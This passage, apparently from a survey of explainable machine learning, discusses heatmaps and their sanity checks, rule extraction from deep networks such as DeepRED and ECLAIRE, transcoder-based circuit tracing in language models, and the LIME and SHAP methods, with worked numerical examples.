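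The two models recognized horses almost equally well. But in a photograph of a horse, the network's heatmap highlighted the animal, while the Fisher-vector heatmap put nearly all the relevance in the bottom left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. Removing the tag completely changed the Fisher-vector heatmap but barely changed the network's. The SVM had learned to associate the tag with horses. Its average heatmap over a sample of horse pictures also showed high relevance in that corner, so the effect was not limited to one photograph.

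The test score did not reveal the problem, because the test photographs had the same tags. The researchers expected the SVM to do considerably worse on horse photographs without the tags. The Fisher-vector model similarly recognized boats mostly by the water below them. For sheep, it used the texture of the wool and some of the grass, while the network used the animal's outline.

To measure this for all classes, they divided the average relevance per pixel outside the box marking an object by the average inside it. The Fisher-vector model generally had the higher ratio, especially for boats and aeroplanes. A little of the difference may arise because the Fisher-vector heatmaps are coarser, as *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) notes when it returns to this comparison. Their relevance spreads evenly over whole patches, some of which must cross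 the edge of a box, but this can't explain relevance in a distant corner of the image.

*Analyzing Classifiers* attributes the difference partly to the network's depth. The experiment can't establish this, because the models also had different training. The network had first learned 1,000 classes from ImageNet and then trained on the 2012 edition of Pascal VOC, while the Fisher-vector model used only the 2007 edition, the source of the test photographs. Perhaps an SVM trained on the network's data would have ignored the tag.

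The copyright tag is still the best example in this literature of local explanations revealing a fault in a whole model. Averaging worked because the tag was always in the same corner, and would have been much less informative if its position had varied.

### From kernels to networks and back

Only Klaus-Robert Müller, of the Technical University of Berlin, co-wrote both the earlier paper on kernel gradients and the 2015 paper on relevance propagation. He also worked on the Fisher-vector comparison. A senior researcher, he took local explanation from kernels to deep networks with mostly new colleagues.

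But his group was not the first to do so. Simonyan and colleagues at Oxford, who knew the Berlin paper, had applied the gradient to a deep network two years earlier. They too had changed models, having used Fisher vectors in their 2012 ImageNet challenge entry. The technique seems to have spread to deep networks because image researchers were adopting them, and its spread didn't depend on any one group.

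In 2018 the Berlin researchers returned to kernel models and explained them by converting them into neural networks. Kauffmann and colleagues worked with the one-class SVM, which learns from normal examples only and detects anomalies. It gives each input x a score g(x) = Σ αⱼ k(uⱼ, x), where the uⱼ are the support vectors, and a low score means that x is unusual. With a Gaussian kernel, both the score and its slope are close to zero far from the data, so a gradient is least useful for the most extreme anomalies.

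They therefore measure how unusual an input is by o(x) = −log g(x), which keeps growing with distance. They rewrite this as a network with two layers:

hⱼ = ‖x − uⱼ‖² / 2s² − log αⱼ

o = −log Σⱼ exp(−hⱼ)

The first layer measures the distance to each support vector, and the second is a smooth version of taking the smallest distance, so an input is unusual if it is far from every support vector. The rewriting leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but gives it layers through which relevance can pass. Relevance goes first to the nearest support vectors and then to the features, in proportion to the squared difference along each one.

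With one support vector at (0, 0), a weight of 1 and s = 1, the input (3, 4) gives o = 25/2 = 12.5. The squared differences are 9 and 16, so the features receive 4.5 and 8. The original score at that point is about 0.000004, and neither of its slopes is larger than 0.00002.

In one experiment, Kauffmann and colleagues altered a photograph of a grid by adding a circle too faint for people to see, then trained the SVM on small patches of the same photograph. The heatmap highlighted the altered edges, which an ordinary edge detector could not distinguish from the rest of the grid.

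For normal inputs, the explanation stops at the support vectors. If a model has only one support vector, an input that coincides with it lies at the top of a symmetrical peak, where no direction matters more than another. In that case, a list of similar examples is the better explanation, and a kernel model already provides one.

Kauffmann and colleagues created layers in models that had none, because layers were useful for relevance propagation. This reversed the approach of the previous decade, when researchers had tried to turn SVMs into rules and layers made a model harder to convert.

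### Heatmaps from randomised networks

An edge detector can outline a dog without using the network at all, so a heatmap that outlines the dog may look convincing without explaining the network. In *Sanity checks for saliency maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that replaces the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down, and compares the heatmaps before and after. If the heatmaps remain similar, the explanation method seems not to depend on what the network has learned, and Adebayo and colleagues suggested discarding such methods. The plain gradient did well on this test, while guided backpropagation, a variant that passes back only positive values, did badly.

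Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that another test gives almost the opposite ranking. Using three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the 30 regions of each photograph that a heatmap rated highest. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation do poorly under randomisation, but they found regions that affected the network's output much more than those found by the gradient or by the gradient times the input. In networks of rectified linear units, the gradient times the input equals the basic propagation rule, so the good results must come from the modified versions.

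They explain the conflict partly by arguing that the randomisation test favours noisy heatmaps. The test compares heatmaps using structural similarity, which depends on how far the values in two images vary together. Two heatmaps of pure random noise don't vary together, so a method that ignored the network and drew random dots would get nearly the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which gives them an advantage on this test.

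Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should partly survive randomisation. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no set of weights above them can make the grass relevant. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain dominant. Suppose half of a unit's inputs are ten times as large as the other half, and the unit gets new random weights. They prove that the chance of the small inputs together outweighing a positive contribution from the large ones is at most about 3%. In a network with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer left the output scores strongly correlated with the originals and barely changed the heatmaps.

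The argument about noise is convincing, and it rules out using the randomisation test to rank methods. Binder and colleagues still accept that test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation affects a heatmap. They concede that their own test also has faults, because a partly blurred photograph is an unnatural input and the result depends on how one alters the image. Their test also derives from the pixel-inverting test of 2015, and five of the six people who introduced relevance propagation co-wrote the reply, so confirmation from another group would be stronger evidence.

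Their argument about the lower layers limits what heatmaps can explain. If much of a heatmap stays the same whatever the upper layers do, that part shows where the network detected strong features, but it can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

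## DeepRED and later attempts to simplify deep networks

The difficulty of turning many-layered networks into rules was probably not the main reason researchers moved to heatmaps, though people often cite it. If it had been, one would expect researchers to have tried rule extraction on deep networks and failed before looking for something else. But Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016) wrote in *DeepRED* that they knew of no rule extractor that anyone had explicitly tested on a deep network, three years after Simonyan and colleagues produced heatmaps for one.

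The gap is odd because pedagogical methods only query the model, and Zilke and his colleagues point out that most of them should work on deep networks without major changes.

Another obstacle may have been a lack of available software. In his master's thesis on the same project, *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, Zilke writes that the only existing extraction program he could still get was TREPAN, and that the researchers he wrote to confirmed that their own programs were no longer available. Anyone who had trained a deep network already had software for computing gradients, because training needs them, but would have had to write most rule extractors from scratch.

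### A tree for every layer

DeepRED is a decompositional method. It extends CRED, which Sato and Tsukimoto designed in 2001 for networks with one hidden layer. It starts by running the training examples through the network and recording the activation of every hidden unit. For each class, the tree program C4.5 then learns to predict the network's answer from the activations in the last hidden layer. The resulting tree might contain this rule:

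IF h₂ > 0.5 AND h₁ ≤ 0.6 THEN class 1

Here h₁ and h₂ are hidden units. For each condition, such as h₂ being above 0.5, DeepRED then grows a tree that predicts from the previous layer whether the condition holds. It repeats this until the trees refer only to input features.

The last step, merging, removes the hidden units by substitution. Suppose h₂ > 0.5 holds in three cases:

- i₀ > 0.5
- i₀ ≤ 0.5 and i₁ = a
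- i₀ ≤ 0.5 and i₁ = b

Suppose also that h₁ ≤ 0.6 holds in two cases:

- i₂ > 0.3
- i₂ ≤ 0.3 and i₁ = c

The rule for class 1 needs both conditions, so DeepRED combines every case from one list with every case from the other, which gives six rules. Two of them require i₁ to have two different values at once, so DeepRED deletes them and keeps four.

The number of combinations grows very fast as layers are added. Suppose every rule has two conditions, and each condition takes three rules to express in terms of the layer before. With one hidden layer, a single rule about that layer becomes 3² = 9 rules about the inputs, each with four conditions. With two hidden layers, each of those four conditions again expands into three rules, which gives 9 × 3⁴ = 729 rules with eight conditions each. A third hidden layer brings the total to 729 × 3⁸, or about 4.8 million. Deleting contradictory rules and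 redundant conditions helps a lot in practice, but Zilke notes that the number of intermediate rules can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

Errors can also build up from layer to layer, because each tree only approximates the units it describes. If each of three stages independently erred 5% of the time and the errors never cancelled, the final rules would agree with the network on about 86% of inputs.

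Zilke and his colleagues accepted these difficulties because they wanted to find out what the hidden units had learned. A tree grown only from a network's inputs and outputs can't show that.

### Five small networks

DeepRED was tested on five networks. One recognised a single handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, and another recognised one letter of the alphabet from 16 measurements of its shape. Two had learned artificial rules on five features. The fifth was built by hand to compute parity on eight inputs, using small groups of units that each check whether two signals differ.

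Each run had a limit of 10,000 megabytes of memory and 24 hours. The runs differed in how much training data DeepRED used, how large its trees could grow, and whether it first removed unimportant inputs.

| | Digit | Letter | Artificial I | Artificial II | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input features | 784 | 16 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Units in the hidden layers | 10, 5 | 40, 30 | 10, 5 | 10, 5 | 8, 4, 4, 2, 2 |
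| Accuracy of the network | 98.8% | 97.3% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Runs | 21 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 12 |
| Finished | 4 | 26 | 11 | 23 | 12 |
| Ran out of memory | 7 | 10 | 24 | 13 | 0 |
| Ran out of time | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

(The paper describes the digit task as separating ones from the rest. According to the thesis the digit was zero, and the 5,923 training examples of it match the number of zeros in MNIST.)

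About 46% of the runs failed. Every memory failure happened during merging, which is consistent with the calculation above. Even on Artificial I, with five features and 15 hidden units, two thirds of the runs ran out of memory.

But DeepRED never failed on the deepest network, which has five hidden layers. That network's units have few connections, which keeps the trees small and merging manageable. So the number of layers alone is a poor predictor of whether DeepRED will finish.

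DeepRED also had its best result on parity, where it used 150 of the 256 possible inputs to extract rules that matched the network on all 256. C4.5 applied directly to the network's answers, a simple pedagogical method, never did better than chance. DeepRED can learn each small group of units separately, so it doesn't need every combination of all eight inputs. For parity on four inputs, the examples 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110 would be enough, because together they give each group all four combinations of its two signals.

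The extracted rules were perfect but hardly readable. There were 128 of them with eight conditions each, 1,024 conditions in total, and ordinary IF-THEN rules for parity can't be any shorter.

Results on the artificial tasks were mixed. On Artificial I, DeepRED reached a fidelity of about 93% with four rules and 12 conditions, while a comparable plain tree needed 265 conditions for about 92%. But DeepRED's short rule set missed one of the three rules that define the data, which compares x₃ with x₄ and x₄ with x₅. Trees that test one feature at a time have difficulty representing comparisons between features, which a network can represent easily. On Artificial II, which suits trees better, the plain tree was shorter and more faithful than DeepRED's rules.

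The digit network was the only one that worked on pixels. A plain tree imitated it with a fidelity of about 94% using eight conditions, while DeepRED needed 120,426 conditions for the same fidelity. DeepRED's smallest rule set for this network had a single condition and a fidelity of 87%. In one unsuccessful run, DeepRED extracted 275,104 rules but reached the 24-hour limit before the program had finished measuring their fidelity.

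So this deep network was easy to imitate without using its internal structure, but that doesn't show that eight tests on single pixels explain how it recognises a digit.

These networks were also tiny. The digit network had 7,917 weights and biases, fewer than the telephone-fault models Craven worked with in 1996. The experiments show that merging can fail on a small network, but they don't show how well a plain tree would imitate an image classifier with millions of weights.

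### Making the network easier to extract

The parity result depended on the hand-built network. In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017) tried DeepRED on fully connected networks of the same shape that had learned parity by ordinary training. When DeepRED saw only some of the inputs, its rules were right on at most half of the others. Most of the logic was in the rules between the inputs and the first hidden layer, which overfitted the training examples.

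They therefore changed the networks before extracting anything. Their program removed connections one at a time, retrained the network, and restored a connection if accuracy fell by more than 1%. In some experiments they also pushed each hidden unit towards being fully on or fully off, so that a single threshold would describe it.

The effect is easy to see in one of their examples, a network that had learned this formula:

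(x₁ and x₃ and x₅) or (x₂ and not x₀ and not x₃ and not x₄ and not x₅)

In the original network, one condition on a first-layer unit took five rules, each with three or four inputs. After both changes, every first-layer condition involved at most two inputs, and a person could trace the formula through the layers.

The tests used 20 logical formulas and networks with three hidden layers. When the program had access to a quarter of the possible inputs, rules from the thinned networks were more accurate than C4.5 on the remaining inputs for 16 of the 20 formulas. Without thinning, looking inside the network gave no significant advantage over C4.5. The method still failed on parity, with accuracies of 50% or below.

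Craven's objection that special training may produce a different model applies here too. González and her colleagues could check that the new network still computed nearly the same formula, because they knew all the right answers, but nobody has a complete list of right answers for real data.

### Trees with soft decisions

Frosst and Hinton, of Google Brain, changed the tree instead of the network. Their 2017 paper, *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, attributes the difficulty of explaining deep networks to distributed representations, in which many units, rather than one, represent a concept. They wanted to express the network's knowledge as a hierarchy of decisions.

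*A Survey of Techniques All Classifiers Can Learn from Deep Networks* (2019) describes how the tree works. Each internal node has a filter w, with one weight per input feature, and a bias b. Instead of sending an input firmly left or right, the node computes a probability of going right:

p = σ(β(w·x + b))

Larger values of β bring p closer to 0 or 1. Each leaf holds a probability for every class. If an input goes right with probability 0.9 at the first node and 0.8 at the next, it reaches the leaf at the end of that path with probability 0.72. Because these probabilities change smoothly, gradient descent can train the whole tree at once, as it does a network.

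A soft tree trained with a network's help predicts new cases better than one trained directly on the data, as Craven and Shavlik had found with TREPAN. It is still less accurate than the network.

Each node in such a surrogate tree is in effect a small linear model, which is much harder to read than a condition like "blood sugar above 120". For images of 28 by 28 pixels, each node has 784 weights, so a path through eight nodes involves 6,272 of them. The natural way to read a node's weights is to display them as a heatmap, and the reader then has to judge what the bright and dark areas have in common.

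Frosst and Hinton built a surrogate for the whole model, but they wanted to explain single predictions. They write in their abstract that it is hard to see why a network makes a particular decision on a particular test case.

### How simple a rule for one layer can be

In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) cite Frosst and Hinton for the view that extracting rules for hidden units is unproductive. They test this view by measuring how complex the rules have to be in each layer of a deep network.

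They used M-of-N rules like those of Towell and Shavlik. For each hidden unit, their program picks a threshold that turns its activation into a yes-or-no answer, and does the same for the unit's inputs. It sorts the inputs by the size of their weights and tries every value of M for the first input, the first two, the first three, and so on. This takes a number of trials proportional to n² for n inputs, where a full search would take exponentially many. The program then picks the rule with the lowest value of

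error + β × complexity

where β sets how much a complicated rule counts against itself. To measure complexity, they write the M-of-N rule out as ordinary rules and count the conditions. A 3-of-4 rule becomes four rules with three conditions each, 12 in all, and a 5-of-13 rule becomes 1,287 rules with 6,435 conditions in all. They take the logarithm of this count and divide it by the largest value possible for that number of inputs, so the result runs from 0 to 1. For a unit with 25 inputs, the two rules score about 0.14 and 0.49.

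The 5-of-13 and 3-of-4 rules both describe a first-layer unit in a network that classifies pictures of clothing. The unit responds to a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. The 3-of-4 rule had about 1.7 times the error of the 5-of-13 rule, and a one-condition rule had about five times the error of the 5-of-13 rule.

The main experiment used three networks trained on MNIST. Each had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image, followed by a layer of 128 units and an output layer. In the early layers, rules of moderate complexity still got about 6 to 7% of cases wrong. In the two networks that learned the task in the usual way, the 128-unit layer was the hardest to describe. Even the most complicated rules left errors there, perhaps because many inputs each had a small effect and no short list could include them all.

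Rules for the output layer, by contrast, agreed with it 98.7% of the time on MNIST, with a complexity of 0.06. On a set of face photographs, agreement reached 99.9% with a complexity of 0.024. Some rules used just three of the 128 units.

The third MNIST network was an autoencoder, meaning its lower layers had first learned to compress and reconstruct images without class labels. The abstract lists autoencoders among the successes for the output layer, but the results section reports that no rule of any complexity was accurate there.

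These measurements are somewhat optimistic for a whole network, because the researchers fed each layer's rules the network's own activations. In a chain of rules from pixels to classes, errors from earlier layers would carry over. Even a good rule for the output layer also refers to hidden units, and a reader can't interpret "at least two of units 17, 40 and 95" without knowing what those units respond to.

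Odense and d'Avila Garcez think rule extraction may be impossible as a general method for explaining a network's internal logic. They suggest using rules for the output layer and importance scores for the hidden units that appear in those rules. Heatmaps would then supplement rules. They add that a more thorough search might find better rules, which is a fair caveat because their method of sorting inputs by weight can miss the best rule when inputs are correlated. On small networks, the method did nearly as well as a search that guarantees the best rule of its kind, but that search ran out of memory on a network with only 25 hidden units.

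In a side experiment, they made 1,000 images with small changes designed to fool the MNIST network, and the network misclassified all of them. With rules in place of its output layer, it classified 376 correctly. That may be useful as a defence, but on those 376 images the rules gave a different answer from the network they were supposed to describe.

### Adding rules instead of multiplying them

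*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduced ECLAIRE, a method that removed the step that had made DeepRED run out of memory. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE learns a separate set of rules that predict the network's final answer directly from that layer. It then treats each rule's combined conditions as one yes-or-no question and grows a single tree to answer it from the input features.

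In the earlier example, DeepRED replaced each of two conditions with three rules, which combined into nine. If a single tree can predict whether both conditions hold using three rules, ECLAIRE keeps only those three. Replacing ten such rules in a layer would give 30 rules, and doing this for three layers would give 90. The final rules vote on the class. With ECLAIRE, an extra layer adds rules instead of multiplying the existing ones, and the bound on running time grows in proportion to the number of hidden layers.

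The drawback is that the rules no longer show how one layer computes its values from the layer before. ECLAIRE uses the network's hidden layers mainly to find useful tests to apply to the inputs.

The researchers compared it with DeepRED, using a newer tree program for both methods, and with a plain tree trained only on the network's outputs. The table gives fidelity, with the number of rules in brackets, averaged over five splits of the data.

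| Task | Hidden layers | Plain tree | DeepRED | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two of ten features differ? | 3 | 53% (1) | 88.1% (9,150) | 91.4% (87) |
| Breast cancer, molecular type | 2 | 93.0% (22) | 92.3% (4,141) | 94.7% (48) |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 2 | 89.3% (13) | 89.3% (599) | 89.4% (30) |
| Particle physics, MAGIC data | 3 | 85.4% (58) | 81.0% (5,143) | 87.4% (396) |
| Particle physics, MiniBooNE data | 5 | 94.1% (151) | 86.4% (263) | 94.6% (1,485) |
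| 26 letters | 2 | 60.3% (468) | 4.1% (16,203) | 55.7% (1,219) |

ECLAIRE is clearly better than DeepRED. Its number of rules also varies much less from one split to the next, whereas the standard deviation of DeepRED's rule count was larger than the average on the artificial task in the first row. But ECLAIRE is still far from ideal on that task, since it produced 87 rules when two would describe the task perfectly.

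For the argument from depth, the plain tree matters more. On the medical and physics data it comes within about two percentage points of ECLAIRE, with fewer rules every time. On the MiniBooNE data, which had about 130,000 training examples, it took under a minute and a half, and ECLAIRE took 49 minutes. That network has five hidden layers, and a tree that ignores all of them still agrees with it 94% of the time. (The tissue-type result means less than it seems to, because 91% of the patients belong to one class.)

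The worst results come from a letter classifier with only two hidden layers. No method imitated it well, although a variant of ECLAIRE that also learned rules directly from the input features reached 64.7%. The same tree program couldn't accurately describe 26 letters in terms of 16 measurements. It did almost as badly when it learned from the true letters without any network, getting 63% right while the network got 95%, so depth can't explain the poor results. Zilke and his colleagues had more success with the same kind of data when they asked only about one letter.

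The comparison isn't a clean test of depth, since the tasks differ in many other ways. A better test would be to train networks of different depths on the same data and extract rules from each. Still, the argument from depth seems to apply only to one family of methods. Decompositional extraction gets harder with each layer, at least if it has to merge rules from layer to layer. Pedagogical extraction has trouble when the function itself is complicated, which can happen in a shallow network too.

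Simplification of deep networks works best on tabular data with meaningful columns, a few classes, and patterns that a tree can find by testing one feature at a time. It also works for some output layers. It does badly with many classes, with parity and similar functions, and with the middle layers of image networks. A tree that tests individual pixels may explain little even if it closely matches the network.

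Researchers still disagree about what limits these methods. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) reports that decompositional methods typically work only on very small networks, because the search grows exponentially with the number of input attributes rather than the number of layers. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that uses a network's internal structure to turn it into a decision tree in polynomial time. The algorithm requires the network's internal values to represent the partial paths of a tree linearly, so it helps only if the network has already learned something tree-like.

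New extraction methods continue to appear. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) derives logic rules from a deep network's structure. *Bern2Edge* (2026) obtains rules from the shape of specially chosen activation functions and is intended for small devices.

### Replacement models for language models

Researchers studying language models have returned to building a more readable copy of a network, but they use the copy to explain one input at a time. A language model takes a text, called a prompt, as input and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. It contains attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are small networks that process each position separately. Many units in an MLP are active at once, so it is hard to tell what each one contributes.

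A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP. It has more units than the original, but training penalises it for using many of them at once, so only a few are active on each input. People can often describe what these units, called features, respond to. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders for language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The penalty brings back the conflict between fidelity and simplicity, because a transcoder with fewer active features is usually easier to read but less faithful.

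In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey, Pearce and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones. They called the result a replacement model. Like DeepRED, the method uses a network's internal values to replace its parts with something simpler, but it does not merge these replacements into a description of the whole network, as DeepRED does.

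Instead, the researchers choose a prompt and draw an attribution graph for it. The graph shows which features were active and how much each one added to later features and to the predicted token. The researchers hold the attention patterns fixed at their values on that prompt. This makes the effect of one feature on another linear, so they can calculate it by multiplication. The graph does not explain why the model attended to the positions it did.

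According to Knowledge Atlas' notes on *Circuit Tracing*, the replacement model built with the largest transcoder predicts the same most likely token as the original model on 50% of prompts. That is well above chance, because a language model chooses from thousands of tokens, whereas guessing would be right half the time in a two-class task. But on the other half of the prompts, the readable replacement model and the original would continue the text differently.

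The explanation becomes local in a stricter sense when the replacement model is corrected for a particular prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* distinguishes this local replacement model from the full one, which passes on the transcoder's outputs unchanged. If an MLP's output is 10 and the transcoder produces 8, the full model passes 8 to later layers, while the local model adds the missing 2 and passes on 10.

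With these corrections, the local model reproduces the original's output on that prompt by construction, so the agreement is no evidence that the explanation is right. The corrections themselves are unexplained. *circuit-tracer*, a software package on PyPI, shows them in the graph as "error nodes" beside the features. If most of the influence in a graph runs through error nodes, the graph explains very little, even though it matches the model perfectly.

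A more serious objection is that a transcoder can reproduce a model's outputs without computing them the way the model does. The LessWrong post *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small logical model whose workings were known. Suppose a model first checks whether A and B are both true, then combines the result with C in a later layer. A cross-layer transcoder could learn one feature for "A, B and C" that writes directly to the later layer. The outputs would be the same for every input, but the graph would show one step where the model takes two. The penalty on active features encourages this, because one active feature is penalized less than two.

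Fidelity can't detect such a fault, since it only compares answers. This mattered less for TREPAN, because nobody thought the branches of its trees were steps inside the network. An attribution graph is supposed to show those steps, so it needs a different kind of test. One option is to change a feature's value and see whether the model's output changes as the graph predicts. Users can do this with *circuit-tracer*.

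Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended the method, and Neuronpedia presents their work. But the LessWrong post also reports preliminary evidence of the problem in real language models. For the same behaviour, cross-layer transcoders and transcoders that stay within one layer sometimes suggest sharply different circuits, which can't both match the path the model takes.

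## LIME and SHAP: explaining one prediction of any model

Researchers fitted surrogates around single cases before they applied the idea to language models. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which simplifies a model only in the neighbourhood of one input. Like TREPAN, LIME runs artificial inputs through the black box and trains a readable model on the outputs, but all of its inputs are altered copies of the case that needs explaining.

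Ribeiro and colleagues thought it was hard to find a surrogate that matched a complex model everywhere and that people could still read. They raised the same difficulty about the Parzen-window imitation that Baehrens and colleagues used. They did not object to whole-model surrogates in principle, since one that matched the model everywhere would also match it near each input, but they thought matching it near a single input was much more feasible.

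This argument applies to any complex model, with or without layers. The models explained in the LIME paper included SVMs and random forests as well as a deep network.

### How LIME works

LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise. For a text, these are its words, even if the classifier represents them as long lists of numbers. For an image, they are super-pixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Super-pixels avoid much of the trouble that pixels caused for rules, because a reader sees a patch of fur or snow instead of a coordinate.

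LIME then makes altered copies by removing random sets of components, which for an image means turning patches grey. It runs each copy z through the model to get f(z), and records which components remain as a list z′ of ones and zeros. Finally it looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The first part measures how badly g imitates f near the input x:

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

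D is the distance between the copy and the original, so copies that have lost little count most. The width σ sets how fast the weight πₓ falls as D grows. The second part, Ω(g), penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models and set Ω to zero for up to K non-zero weights and to infinity beyond that, so the explanation may name at most K components. Finding the best K components exactly would take too long, so they choose them with the Lasso, a form of regression that drives many weights to zero, and then fit their weights by least squares.

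### A three-word review

Suppose a classifier gives the probability that the review "plot not good" is positive, and the word "plot" never affects that probability. There are only eight ways to keep or remove three words, so we can use each variant once instead of drawing at random. Let D² be the number of words removed, and choose σ so that each removal divides the variant's weight by four. The table shows the four variants that keep "plot".

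| Other words kept | Model's probability | Weight | LIME's linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "good" | 0.10 | 1 | 0.13 |
| "good" | 0.90 | 1/4 | 0.79 |
| "not" | 0.40 | 1/4 | 0.29 |
| neither | 0.50 | 1/16 | 0.95 |

The best linear fit, with a constant term, starts at 0.95 and adds −0.66 for "not", −0.16 for "good" and 0 for "plot". Its output is close to the classifier's for the full review, off by about 0.11 when either "not" or "good" is removed, and badly wrong when both are removed. Local fidelity means that the linear model agrees with the classifier near the review but may not elsewhere.

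The negative weight for "good" is correct. In this review "good" follows "not", and removing it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.40, even though "good" on its own raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.90.

Such a fit cannot explain some behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No set of patches can explain that label, because the tone covers the whole image. A model may also be so irregular that no linear model fits it, even near the input being explained.

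LIME isn't especially fast. With 5,000 altered copies of the input, explaining one prediction took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 trees, but around ten minutes for Google's Inception image network. Heatmaps may have caught on partly because gradients are quick to compute, but speed can't explain why people took up LIME.

### Posting, Host and Re

To test whether LIME finds the words a model uses, Ribeiro and colleagues trained readable classifiers on book and DVD reviews and limited them to ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of them, and the Parzen-window gradients recovered fewer. Removing words one at a time, as Martens and Provost had done, worked poorly on decision trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction. The test measures only whether a method finds the right words, so a method could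 pass it with the wrong weights.

An SVM with a Gaussian kernel, a kind of model that had been hard to extract rules from, classified newsgroup messages as "Christianity" or "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test messages. LIME's explanation of one prediction included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.

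The researchers then removed many such words from the training data and trained a second SVM. It scored lower than the first on the newsgroup test, at 88.6%, but on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects it scored 69.0%, against 57.3% for the first. For each version of the experiment, they recruited 100 people online who knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts. Each person saw both SVMs' explanations of six messages, with six highlighted words per explanation, and had to pick the SVM that would do better in the real world. Most correctly picked the second SVM, even though the first had scored higher on the newsgroup test.

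In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight were correct, and the two errors were a husky in snow classified as a wolf and a wolf without snow classified as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the image patches LIME highlighted.

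| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No control group looked at the same ten pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from the second look, though it's hard to believe that all of it does. The bigger limitation is that the fault was simple and filled a patch of the picture. If the fault had depended on a combination of patches, highlighting would not have shown students the combination, and they might not have recognised the fault.

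### SHAP and the division of a score

The Ljubljana researchers had already used Shapley values to explain single predictions by averaging over the orders in which one can reveal the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on this in SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

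where M is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known, and |S| is the size of the set. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee use a sickness score that is 0 without symptoms, 5 with either fever or cough alone, and 2 with both. With two features, each fraction is ½. For a patient with both symptoms,

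φ(fever) = ½ · (5 − 0) + ½ · (2 − 5) = 1

and cough gets 1 as well, by the same sum. Together they account for the score of 2. In a second example, three men scored 5, 4 and 0 in a quiz and shared a prize of $5 for the highest score. The formula gives them $3, $2 and nothing. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the sickness score and 52 to divide the prize, and the most common answers were much closer to SHAP than to the other methods they tried. That is evidence that people find the division fair. It isn't evidence that the scores help anyone predict what the model will do: curing this patient's fever would raise the sickness score from 2 to 5, although fever has a positive score.

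Lundberg and Lee unify six existing methods by treating any explanation as a model in its own right and showing that all six share one form, a constant plus one number for each component that is present. The six are LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation, three earlier methods based on Shapley values, and DeepLIFT, which traces how a network's output differs from its output on a reference input. Lundberg and Lee then require three properties. The numbers must add up to the model's output, absent components must get zero, and a component's number must not fall if the model changes so that the component contributes at least as much as before in every combination of components. Only Shapley values have this form and all three properties.

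The theorem is sound, but "unified" overstates the result. The six methods, which don't include the plain gradient, share a form but can still give six different sets of numbers. The theorem is a reason to prefer Shapley values only for someone who wants the properties it assumes.

The link to LIME is closer than a shared form. Lundberg and Lee prove that LIME's regression yields Shapley values if one drops the complexity penalty and replaces the distance weights with

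π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where k is the number of components kept and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose them. With three components, every variant that keeps one or two has a weight of ⅓. The full input and the empty one have infinite weight, so the fit must match the model exactly at both.

For "plot not good", SHAP starts from 0.50, the score of the empty review, and assigns −0.45 to "not", +0.05 to "good" and 0 to "plot", for a total of 0.10. LIME gave "good" −0.16. SHAP divides up the whole difference in score between the empty review and the actual one, while LIME describes the effect of small changes to the actual one. SHAP therefore explains a single prediction but isn't local in LIME's sense, since variants far from the input can affect its scores as much as near ones.

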